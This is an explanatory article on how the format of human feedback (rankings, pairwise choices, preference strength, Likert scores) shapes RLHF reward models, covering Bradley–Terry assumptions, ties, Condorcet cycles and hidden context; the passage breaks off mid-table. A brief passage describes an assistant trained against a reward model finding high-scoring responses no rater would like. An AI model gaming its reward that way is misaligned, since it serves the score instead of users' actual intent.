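# Rankings, pairwise choices and Likert scores: how the format of human feedback shapes judgments of whether an AI response met the user's intent

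## What is a rater asked to judge, and how does the answer train a model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it mostly on language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A rater, also called a labeler, annotator or crowdworker in research papers, reads a request and one or more of a model's responses, then records which response is better or how good each one is. The developer uses these judgments to train the assistant to write more responses like the ones raters approved.

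Most later work follows the version of the method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a family of models trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) now places the method within "post-training", the work that follows a model's first long training on web text. Post-training also includes practice on model answers and on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. AI models now supply some of the judgments, in proportions that the leading developers do not publish. Human raters still supply judgments too. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "preference selection" first among the tasks of its paid workers.

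A rater may be asked to rank several responses, choose between two, say how strongly they prefer one to the other, or score each response on its own.

### Why developers ask people

Reinforcement learning trains a system with a reward, a number that is higher when the system does better. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most things people want from an assistant come with no score. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) trace this difficulty to users having only an implicit understanding of the task. They add that some intentions may have no crisp formal definition, so a system would have to learn them from examples.

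A rule written by hand tends to miss part of what a person wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple formula can roughly describe the goal, but a robot trained on it will often satisfy the formula and leave the person dissatisfied. Similarly, a rule that rewards short emails gives its highest score to an empty one.

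People can often recognise a good result without being able to define it or produce it. Christiano and colleagues built their method on this. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game and asked which was better. Lambert likewise argues that, for text, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing the good one.

Leike and colleagues assume that judging an outcome is easier than producing it for many tasks, but not all. Their counterexample is a yes-or-no question, because someone who cannot answer it cannot judge the answer either. Asking for an explanation helps, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce. They also expect some tasks to be too complex for people to evaluate unaided. A rater may therefore be good at judging whether a response is the kind of thing the user wanted but poor at judging whether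 its facts are right.

### From a prompt to a trained assistant

Suppose a user asks a language model, "What do I write to my landlord about the broken boiler?" This request is called the prompt. The model chooses each next word partly at random, so the developer can run it several times on the same prompt and get different responses, say four.

- **Response A** is a message of four sentences, ready to send. It reports that the boiler has failed, gives the date, and asks when someone will repair it.
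- **Response B** contains the same message stretched over a page, with an account of each cold evening and a closing paragraph on tenancy law.
- **Response C** is a fluent, well-organised explanation of why boilers lose pressure.
- **Response D** repeats the question twice and breaks off.

The user wanted a message to send. A provides one, B provides one that is too long, C answers a different question, and D fails altogether.

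A rater now reads the prompt and the responses and makes an intent judgment, which is how well a response does what the user meant by the request. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer the intent of whoever had written the prompt, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. In their written instructions for the final evaluation, being helpful includes answering "the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". The literal question in the boiler prompt is what to put in a message, and a list of points to mention would answer it, but most people would guess that the user would be happier with the message itself.

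The developer then uses the verdicts to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. It usually starts as a copy of a language model. The developer replaces the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs the number. Training adjusts the model until the responses that raters preferred tend to get higher numbers than the alternatives. For the boiler prompt, it might give A 2.1, B 1.4, C −0.6 and D −3.0.

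The purpose of the reward model is to score responses that no rater has seen. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and Christiano and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive to have people supply them all. With a learned reward, their raters had to give feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

In the last step, the developer trains the assistant against the reward model, with no raters involved. The assistant responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT had first learned from about 13,000 prompts with answers written mostly by raters. Its reward model learned from raters' judgments on about 33,000 prompts, and the final stage used about 31,000 prompts without human labels.

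The reward model only approximates the raters, so an assistant that trains against it for long enough will find responses that score well but that no rater would have liked. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the assistant's writing drifts from that of the model it started as. Developers can also collect new judgments on the newly trained assistant's responses and train again. Lambert reports that judgments work best when they concern responses from the model in training or a closely related one.

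In this last stage, the assistant learns about what users mean only through that one number. If raters had tended to favour B because a full page looks thorough, the reward model would score long messages highly, and the assistant would write long messages to landlords.

### Four formats, one example

**Ranking.** The rater orders three or more responses to one prompt from best to worst. Here the order is A, B, C, D. OpenAI's raters did this by dragging each response into a slot, with "Rank 1 (best)" at one end. They could record a tie by putting two responses in the same slot, and the instructions encouraged this where the quality seemed similar.

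**Pairwise choice.** The rater sees two responses and picks the better one. The rater picks A over B, and would also pick C over D, although C is of no use to the tenant. Lambert warns that the chosen response in such data is often not correct, only better than the other one.

**Preference strength.** The rater picks one of two responses and labels how much better it is. For example, a rater might label A "slightly better" than B but "significantly better" than D. Lambert describes a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces a choice.

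**Absolute score.** The rater gives each response a number on a fixed scale, without choosing between responses. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is best, A might get 7, B 5, C 2 and D 1. Some scales attach a description to each number. In Lambert's five-point example, 3 means acceptable but nothing special, and 2 means partially correct but confusing or incomplete.

| Format | What the rater does | Verdict on the boiler prompt |
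|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Orders all the responses | A, then B, then C, then D |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two | A over B |
| Preference strength | Picks the better of two and says by how much | A slightly better than B |
| Absolute score | Scores each response alone, 1 to 7 | A 7, B 5, C 2, D 1 |

*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback formats by whether the rater compares responses or judges a property of one response. Rankings and pairwise choices are comparisons, while scores, yes-or-no labels and written criticism describe properties. A strength label combines the two by attaching a degree to a comparison. According to the survey, people find comparisons natural and easy to make, but each one carries less information than a judgment of a property, which takes more effort to collect.

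Psychologists and survey researchers use "Likert" for short ordered scales, and papers on RLHF apply the word to two different tasks. Lambert uses it for a scale that compares two responses, so the answer gives the strength of the rater's preference. Ouyang and colleagues use it for a 1-to-7 rating of a single response. In the sections below, a Likert score always means an absolute score for a single response.

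Rating interfaces often mix formats. OpenAI's raters first gave each response a 1-to-7 score and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Then they ranked the whole set. The reward model learned from the rankings.

### What the rater may be reporting

Leike and colleagues propose that a system learn a user's intentions from that user's own feedback, and they leave aside the question of whose preferences should count. Christiano and colleagues used hired contractors, but gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task, so the contractors didn't have to guess the goal. A rater judging the boiler prompt has no such description and doesn't know the tenant, so they have to work out the goal from eleven words. As Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, what the user intended may therefore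 differ from what the rater thought was intended.

So a rater may prefer A to B because of what they infer about the user's intent. This tenant seems to want something to send tonight, and A can be sent without changes.

The choice may also rest on the rater's own taste. Some raters like brief messages and would choose A whoever had asked, while others like thoroughness and would choose B. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a similar example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose, and notes that several outputs may be valid under different intentions. A tenant already in a dispute might want the paragraph on the law. B would then be the better response to the same words, and a rater who chose A out of a taste for brevity would be wrong.

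The third basis is a set of written guidelines, which can change the verdict on the same responses. While collecting training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness matter more in most cases. Suppose A contained one false statement about how quickly a landlord must legally act, and B had the law right. A rater could still put A first under the training instructions. Under the evaluation instructions, B would come first, because OpenAI listed legal advice as a high-stakes area. A more helpful response can win only outside those areas, and only if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful.

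*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) names two approaches a developer can choose between. In the prescriptive approach, all raters apply one written standard, as moderators do with a social network's content policy, so a disagreement means that a rater misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. In the descriptive approach, raters give their own views, and their disagreements are part of what the researcher wants to know. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) applies this distinction to data for language models and calls on developers to be clearer about which approach they want.

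Judging a stranger's intent fits neither description well. What the tenant wanted is a matter of fact, so the rater's own view is irrelevant, but no guideline can list what every user means by every request. For borderline cases, OpenAI's instructions asked raters "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help with the task. That is a sensible question, but it encourages raters to substitute their own taste for the user's intent. A recorded choice of "A over B" doesn't show which of the two the rater used.

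### What to ask of each format

Four questions apply to every format, and the boiler prompt shows why the answers may differ.

A rater who gives response B a Likert score of 5 today might give it 4 next month, and a colleague might give it 6. Both would still rank response A above B, but they might not if the two responses are close enough.

The developer learns nothing about C or D from a single choice of A over B. A ranking puts all four responses in order but doesn't show that the drop from B to C is much larger than the drop from A to B. Scores do show this, provided the rater's 5 means the same thing from one prompt to the next.

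A statistical model turns raters' judgments into a reward, and the assumptions it needs depend on the format of the feedback. For pairwise choices and rankings, the usual model is Bradley–Terry, which assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between the scores the model assigns them. Strength labels and absolute scores need other assumptions, for example that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 6 to 7.

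A rater's choice may not reflect the rater's own preferences. Lambert lists as an open problem whether professional raters who are told to follow a set of preferences follow those instructions or their own values. A rater may also have had no settled view of A and B before being asked to choose. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should rule this out before combining raters' judgments.

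## What does a choice between two responses record, and what does the Bradley–Terry model assume?

A pairwise choice records a prompt, two responses, and which response one rater picked. The Bradley–Terry model needs assumptions to turn these records into a reward, and the extent of these assumptions is easier to see after looking at how raters choose.

### How Anthropic collected its choices

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a chat interface where a rater asks for help with any task that text can handle, such as editing a document or talking through a decision. The interface shows two responses, from the same model or two different ones. The rater picks the more helpful and honest response and continues the conversation from it. A conversation typically gives about four comparisons.

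Anthropic's raters wrote the requests themselves, so they knew what they had asked for, whereas InstructGPT's contractors had to guess what a stranger meant. But Anthropic's raters were paid to write requests. A rater who asks about a broken boiler only to fill a work session has no boiler problem to solve, and never finds out whether a message to the landlord gets a reply.

Anthropic mostly left the meaning of "helpful" to the raters' intuition. It told them that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred responses with broken web links. Most raters came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the early data. Anthropic kept those whose chats were sophisticated and varied, guessing that good writers would be good judges. It did not select them for agreement, and its own researchers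 agreed with them only about 63% of the time.

For a second dataset, raters red-teamed the model by trying to draw out something harmful, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful of the two responses. Each conversation continued from the rater's pick, so the red-teaming conversations became more harmful as they went on, while the helpfulness conversations got better. Bai and colleagues came to think that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have raters pick the better response in both tasks.

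The choices came in three batches, and the responses improved from one to the next.

| Where the responses came from | Helpfulness choices | Red-teaming choices |
|---|---|---|
| A language model before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with an early reward model selecting among several attempts, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models that had been through RLHF, with a new version about once a week | 22,000 | none |

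The interface also let raters say how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons at the weakest setting and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight, with no ties. The remaining data therefore didn't distinguish slight preferences from strong ones. The data used to train the reward model also left out who made each choice and why.

### From a choice to a score

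In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to get from choices to a scale. A person who compares two things forms an impression of each, the impression varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever is stronger at that moment. In symbols, the rater's impression of response A is

U(A) = r(A) + noise(A)

where r(A) is a fixed score. The rater picks A over B when U(A) is larger than U(B), which happens when noise(B) − noise(A) is smaller than r(A) − r(B). The chance of picking A therefore depends on the gap between the two scores and on the shape of the noise.

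Thurstone's noise followed the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the variant that most reward models use. Here the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with one long tail, and the noise on A is independent of the noise on B. The difference between two such noises follows the logistic distribution, so

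P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on the other options available.

The reward model scored the four responses to the boiler prompt 2.1 (A), 1.4 (B), −0.6 (C) and −3.0 (D). The gap between A and B is 0.7, and σ(0.7) is about 0.67, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 67 raters in 100 pick A, the short message, over B, the long one. The gap between A and C is 2.7, so the prediction rises to 94 in 100. For A over D, it is more than 99 in 100.

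Training runs this backwards, because the developer has the choices and needs the scores. The loss for each choice, which training tries to make small, is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the model predicts a two-thirds chance that a rater picks A over B, the loss is 0.40 when the rater picks A and 1.10 when the rater picks B. Each choice of A contributes a gradient of size 0.33 that widens the gap between the two responses' scores, and each choice of B contributes one of size 0.67 that narrows it, so the gradients cancel when two-thirds of raters pick A. With many verdicts on one pair, the gap settles where the predicted share matches the observed share. If everyone picks A, the gap keeps growing unless something limits it, such as a penalty on large scores.

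The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all four scores changes none of them. Because raters compare responses to the same prompt, the developer could also add a different constant for each prompt without changing the predictions. A score of 2.1 for a letter to a landlord and 2.1 for a poem therefore need not mean that the two are equally good. A score of zero does not mark the point where a response becomes acceptable either, and all four boiler responses could be poor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly recommends testing a reward model on comparisons not used to train it, instead of treating its raw score as an absolute value.

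The noise in raters' judgments also sets the unit of the scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry only after setting the spread of the logistic distribution to one. A gap of 0.7 could therefore come from a small difference that raters see clearly or from a large one that they judge carelessly. The gap measures how consistently people choose A, not how much better A serves the tenant.

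### What the model takes for granted

The formula packs several assumptions together, and each can fail on the boiler prompt.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| One number holds everything about a response that affects choices | Raters compare A with B on length, but B with C on whether the tenant can send it |
| All raters share one scale | Some raters imagine a tenant in a legal dispute and prefer B |
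| The noise is the same for every pair | Raters easily tell apart two drafts that differ in one sentence, and struggle with two unlike responses |
| Verdicts are independent | One person who dislikes long messages judges hundreds of pairs |
| Other options have no effect | A third response that nearly copies B takes votes from B and few from A |
| There are no cycles | Raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A |

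Because the model gives each response a single number, odds multiply. In the example, the odds are about 2 to 1 for A over B and 7.4 to 1 for B over C, so under the model they must be about 15 to 1 for A over C, whether or not anyone has compared the two. A few comparisons can therefore place many responses on the same scale. Researchers can test the rule by collecting the missing comparison and checking whether the odds match.

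The loss treats choices as independent, but in most datasets they probably aren't. A rater's choices within one conversation have a lot in common, and a small group of people made most of the choices in Anthropic's data. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, measured the problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors prompt two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better response. The votes from 2023 and 2024 varied 1.71 times as much as independent votes would under the model, and a smaller set from 2025 varied 1.13 times as much. This need not bias the scores, but it makes them less certain than the same number of independent votes would.

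### Three readings of one prompt

Suppose a user writes, "Help me with my speech for Saturday." Response X is a finished speech, Y is an outline with advice on what to include, and Z is advice on public speaking. A third of the raters think the user needs a text to read out, so they rank the finished speech first, the outline second and the speaking advice last (XYZ). Another third think the user wants to write the speech themselves, so they rank the outline first, the speaking advice second and the finished speech last (YZX). The remaining third think the user already has a speech and is nervous, so they rank the speaking advice first, the finished speech second, since it might supply a better line or two, and the outline last (ZXY).

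Every rater has a definite, consistent view, but their combined choices form a cycle. The first and third groups prefer X to Y, the first and second prefer Y to Z, and the second and third prefer Z to X, so the preferred response wins each comparison two times in three. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, call this a Condorcet cycle.

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which raters prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If X scores above Y and Y above Z, then X must score above Z. Odds also multiply in the Bradley–Terry model, so odds of 2 to 1 for X over Y and for Y over Z imply odds of 4 to 1 for X over Z, but the real odds here are 1 to 2.

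Where the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. X wins two-thirds of its comparisons with Y and one-third of those with Z, which averages to one half, and Y and Z also average one half. Equal scores match all three averages, so the fitted scores are equal, and the model predicts a one-in-two chance for pairs that raters split two to one. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes the general case, in which the fit to data with cycles moves to the nearest set of choices without them, and the distortion is worst when each outcome is only a win or a loss.

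Training on these equal scores doesn't push the assistant to change how it answers the speech prompt, so it keeps favoring whichever response it gave most often before. The same would happen if all the raters had tossed coins. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative called maximal lotteries, which assigns probabilities to the responses so that no other mix would win a majority against the chosen one. In the speech example, each response gets a probability of one third, so the user receives the one they wanted one time in three. Asking the user what kind of help they need would work better than either method, but it can win only if it is among the responses that raters compare.

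How often these cycles occur depends on how raters differ. If three raters each choose one of the six possible orders at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that this chance approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, if raters draw their orders independently from certain random distributions. Real raters agree much more than random ones would. Nearly everyone puts D last on the boiler prompt, for example, and this much agreement keeps most responses out of any cycle. Cycles are mainly a concern for prompts that people interpret differently.

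### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they were following, or their reading of the prompt. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit on data with hidden context orders responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average probability of beating another response drawn at random. The proof uses the matching of average win rates described above, which Halpern and colleagues trace to a 1929 paper on chess by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

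The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give each response any score. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all prompts and can do worse. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that a simple linear reward model can give a response the lower score even when every rater prefers it.

The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable and gives little weight to how much anyone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. The reward model learns to leave the grant out, which benefits the majority slightly but harms the few who need it much more.

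The same mistake can happen with the boiler prompt. Suppose 60% of tenants with this question have an ordinary repair to report, and the short message A is worth 8 out of 10 to them and the long message B 7. The other 40% are in a dispute, and for them A is worth 2 and B, with its paragraph on the law, is worth 9. On average A is worth 5.6 and B 7.8. If raters are split like the tenants and choose as their group would, 60% pick A, and A gets the higher fitted score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also show that the Borda count ranks responses correctly if the hidden context shifts the value of every response in the same random way. That condition may hold for careless clicking, but not when raters disagree about what the user wanted.

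They tested the idea on Anthropic's data, which mixes choices made under two instructions. Their reward models gave each response a range of possible scores instead of one number. They then measured the share of the variation that came from the responses rather than from something the model could not see. For one version of the model, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness choices, 0.77 on the harmlessness choices and 0.53 on the mixture, where 1 means that the responses explain everything. The drop on the mixture shows that the method can detect a conflict the researchers knew was there. It is less clear why the share is below 1 within each dataset, since differing tastes, differing readings and carelessness would all lower it.

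Ordinary reward models showed the same conflict. The researchers tested them on prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness choices and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

Pairwise data seldom let a developer separate groups of raters afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reviews a proof that choices between pairs cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

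The Borda count also makes a response's score depend on which alternatives are in the dataset. In the speech example, X, Y and Z had equal scores. If a fourth response is added that only rephrases the outline Y, and raters split evenly between the two outlines, X wins two-thirds of its comparisons with each outline and one-third of those with Z, for an average of 5/9. Y averages 1/2 and Z averages 4/9. The finished speech, X, now has the highest score, although the raters' preferences among the original three responses have not changed.

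This problem matters for language models because a model that answers one prompt many times gives many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, though the developer must decide how to measure similarity. Bakshi and colleagues ran a related test with language models as judges. When they added a near-copy of one answer to a choice between two, it took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, which violates Luce's axiom. The shift was small, and within a single prompt it was clear for only two of the four judges.

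### How well do the scores predict choices?

Bai and colleagues checked whether their reward models were calibrated, meaning that the predicted win rates matched the real ones. They grouped pairs that the models had not trained on by the gap between the two scores, then counted how often the rater had picked the higher-scoring response. For a model trained only on helpfulness choices, the real win rates lay very close to the logistic curve. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness choices was slightly under-confident, as raters picked the higher-scoring response a little more often than it predicted.

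That is good evidence that Bradley–Terry scores predict choices on average, for responses like those in the training data. Bai and colleagues found the models less accurate when both responses scored highly, and seriously wrong in some cases once reinforcement learning had raised scores much further. Averaging can also hide the cycle in the speech example. The model predicts an even split for each pair there, but raters split two to one, sometimes for the response listed first and sometimes for the other. Over many prompts these errors cancel, and the calibration plot looks perfect.

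Chatbot Arena allows a finer test because it compares the same chatbots thousands of times. Bakshi and colleagues used 1.8 million votes on 129 chatbots. They compared the direct results between chatbots from different companies with the results implied by each chatbot's record against shared opponents. The two matched almost exactly, with a slope of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. So the rule that odds multiply held up well for chatbots from different companies.

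The Bradley–Terry model underestimated how lopsided votes between related models would be. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while its other results implied 60.3%. On the log-odds scale, votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as lopsided as Bradley–Terry predicts, which turns a predicted 70% into 76%. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of one model and 1.12 for other models from the same company. The multipliers were also above 1 in the smaller 2025 dataset, but the estimates were less precise.

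In Thurstone's version of the model, this may happen because two versions of a chatbot share most of their habits. Whatever sways a rater's impression of one tends to sway the impression of the other, so the effects partly cancel. With less noise in the comparison, raters choose the higher-scored version more often than the scores predict. If unrelated chatbots have independent noise, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between the noise on the two versions.

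This may matter for reward models, whose training pairs often contain two closely related responses because both come from the same model. Bakshi and colleagues call it a hypothesis. They score a chatbot over all prompts, while a reward model scores one response to one prompt.

Evidence on cycles is harder to get. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that most tests assume there are no cycles and look for evidence against that, so finding no cycles may only mean there was too little data. His own test starts by assuming that cycles exist. He tried it on simulated data with 100 to 900 comparisons for every pair, far more than preference datasets have. In Anthropic's protocol, one rater sees two responses at each turn, so the data could never reveal the cycle in the speech example, which requires a third response.

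When the data allow a test, researchers often find cycles. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) reports substantial cycles that earlier analyses of real datasets had missed. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven language models choose repeatedly between pairs of items, such as two jokes or two people in the path of a runaway car. In nearly every test, a single ordering with random noise could not explain the choices. A mixture of up to five orderings usually predicted unseen choices at least as well.

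Fitting the same mixture to human answers to the runaway-car questions gave three orderings. The largest covered 59% of comparisons and favored saving children and pregnant women. Another covered 26% and favored saving doctors, executives and others of high status. These questions were moral dilemmas, so people were not judging responses to a prompt. Chawla and colleagues add that their method cannot distinguish a mixture of orderings from noise that is correlated between items, the kind of noise Bakshi and colleagues propose for related chatbots.

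*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) present models that do not assume a single scale, the first for training language models and the second for comparisons in general. On Arena votes, however, Bakshi and colleagues found that models which allow cycles predicted unseen votes almost no better than Bradley–Terry. Cycles between chatbots therefore seem to be weak when averaged over all prompts. This is weaker evidence about single prompts, because a cycle on one ambiguous request can vanish in an average over thousands of others. One scale is probably a fair approximation for most prompts. The prompts where it fails are likely to include those on which raters disagree about intent, but these prompts can't be identified from the usual data.

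### Keeping the ties

A rater who must choose between two responses cannot record that they are equally good, and the Bradley–Terry model gives ties zero probability. Anthropic left ties out of its data, but Arena records them, and they are common. Bakshi and colleagues found that 35% of comparisons between unrelated chatbots were ties, as were 44% of comparisons between versions of one model.

Statisticians have two standard ways to include ties in the model. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a rater calls a tie when the difference between their impressions of the two responses falls below some threshold. If d is A's score minus B's and h is the threshold, A wins with probability σ(d − h), B wins with probability σ(−d − h), and the remaining probability goes to a tie. In Davidson's model (1970), the probabilities of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are in the ratio e^(d/2) : ν : e^(−d/2),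 where ν sets how common ties are. In both models, ties are most likely between responses with similar scores.

If 100 raters compare responses A and B, and 27 pick A, 13 pick B and 60 call a tie, the gap between the two scores depends on how the developer handles the ties.

| Treatment of ties | Score gap between A and B | Prediction for the next 100 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.73 | About 67 pick A and 33 pick B |
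| Count each as half a win for both | 0.28 | 57 pick A and 43 pick B |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.45 | 27 pick A, 60 tie, 13 pick B |
| Davidson | 0.73 | 27 pick A, 60 tie, 13 pick B |

Dropping the ties makes a pair that most raters could not separate look like a two-to-one preference. Davidson's model estimates the same gap between the two responses but also predicts that most raters would call a tie. It keeps the Bradley–Terry odds between A and B among decisive votes. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that this is why Davidson's model satisfies Luce's axiom and Rao and Kupper's does not. Both models fit the counts for a single pair exactly, but they differ when the same tie parameter is used for many pairs.

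Counting a tie as half a win is cruder than using a model built for ties, such as Davidson's, but it is not arbitrary. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that when every pair has met equally often, Davidson's model gives the same order as awarding two points for a win and one for a tie. A model built for ties also does not always fit better. In *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), Davidson's model did clearly worse than the simple treatments of ties, though that study compared machine-learning algorithms without human judges.

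For chatbots, the evidence favours modelling ties. Bakshi and colleagues added four to six parameters to Bradley–Terry and predicted unseen Arena votes better, mostly because the new model handled ties. One of their main results, the multiplier for versions of one model, fell from 1.37 to 1.21 when they kept every tie instead of dropping them all. Developers can also use models of ties in training. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applies one to reward learning, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* uses both in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the assistant on choices without a separate reward model.

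A tie can mean that both responses serve the user equally well or that the rater cannot tell which is better. A rater with no tie button and no preference has to pick one anyway, and the record looks like any other choice. Chawla and colleagues added a parameter for the share of choices made at random, because language models sometimes write that they are picking at random. To estimate that share for human raters, a developer would need many verdicts on the same pairs, and most preference datasets have only one per pair.

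## What does ranking four to nine responses add to separate pairs?

Ouyang and colleagues had InstructGPT's raters rank between four and nine responses to each prompt to collect comparisons faster. A ranking produces many more comparisons than a single choice, but they overlap, so the developer learns less from them than from the same number of separate choices.

### From one ranking to 36 pairs

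Each response in a ranking beats everything below it, so ranking K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairs. Four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. The rankings that trained InstructGPT's reward model covered 33,207 prompts. With four to nine responses per prompt, they implied between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties.

The researchers dropped tied pairs from training, which loses less information in a ranking than in a single choice. Suppose a rater ranks responses A and B to the boiler prompt as equal, above C and D. Dropping the tie leaves five pairs, in which A and B have identical records, so training treats them alike. If the rater had compared only A and B, dropping the tie would leave no data from that comparison.

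When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit during a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted the training responses too closely and predicted choices between new ones badly. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs, so the model adjusts to the same response up to eight separate times in one pass. InstructGPT's reward model tended to overfit whenever it went through its data more than once, and repeats within a pass had the same effect.

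The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together. The model scores each response once, which takes nine runs for a ranking of nine, whereas Ouyang and colleagues count 36 runs when the pairs are separate. It then computes the loss for every pair from those nine scores, and the whole ranking contributes to a single adjustment. The loss for one prompt is

−(1 / number of pairs) × the sum over all pairs of log σ(r(higher) − r(lower)),

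which is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over the ranking. Each training step used 64 prompts, so it could include up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons. The reward model stopped overfitting, and its accuracy on prompts outside the training set improved a lot.

Averaging gives a ranking of nine responses the same total weight as a ranking of four, so each pair from the longer ranking has one-sixth the weight of a pair from the shorter one.

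### How much a ranking can tell

A ranking of K responses can give a developer at most log₂(K!) bits of information, because K responses have K! = 1 × 2 × … × K possible orders. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Responses ranked | Possible orders | Pairs | Most bits | Bits per response read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
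| 4 | 24 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 36 | 18.5 | 2.05 |

The 36 pairs in a ranking of nine hold only 18.5 bits of information because some verdicts follow from others. A rater who has put A above B and B above C has also put A above C. Even so, a ranking of nine can hold about four times as much information per response read as a single pairwise choice. Getting the same order from pairwise choices would take at least 19 of them, and the rater would have to remember or reread the responses.

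These limits assume a rater who never errs. If raters pick the better response with probability p, one choice tells a developer who had no prior idea which was better

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 84%, a choice provides 0.37 bit of information. At 67%, the share the Bradley–Terry model predicts for the short message A over the long message B, it provides 0.08 bit. A developer would need about a dozen such choices to get as much information as from one error-free choice.

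A reward model also has to learn how far apart two responses are. Fisher information measures how much information an observation provides about an unknown number. For the gap between two Bradley–Terry scores, it is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when raters split evenly. The table applies both measures to the six pairs in the boiler example.

| Pair | Score gap | Predicted share for the better response | Bits about which is better | Fisher information about the gap |
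|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.7 | 67% | 0.08 | 0.222 |
| B over C | 2.0 | 88% | 0.47 | 0.105 |
| C over D | 2.4 | 92% | 0.59 | 0.076 |
| A over C | 2.7 | 94% | 0.66 | 0.059 |
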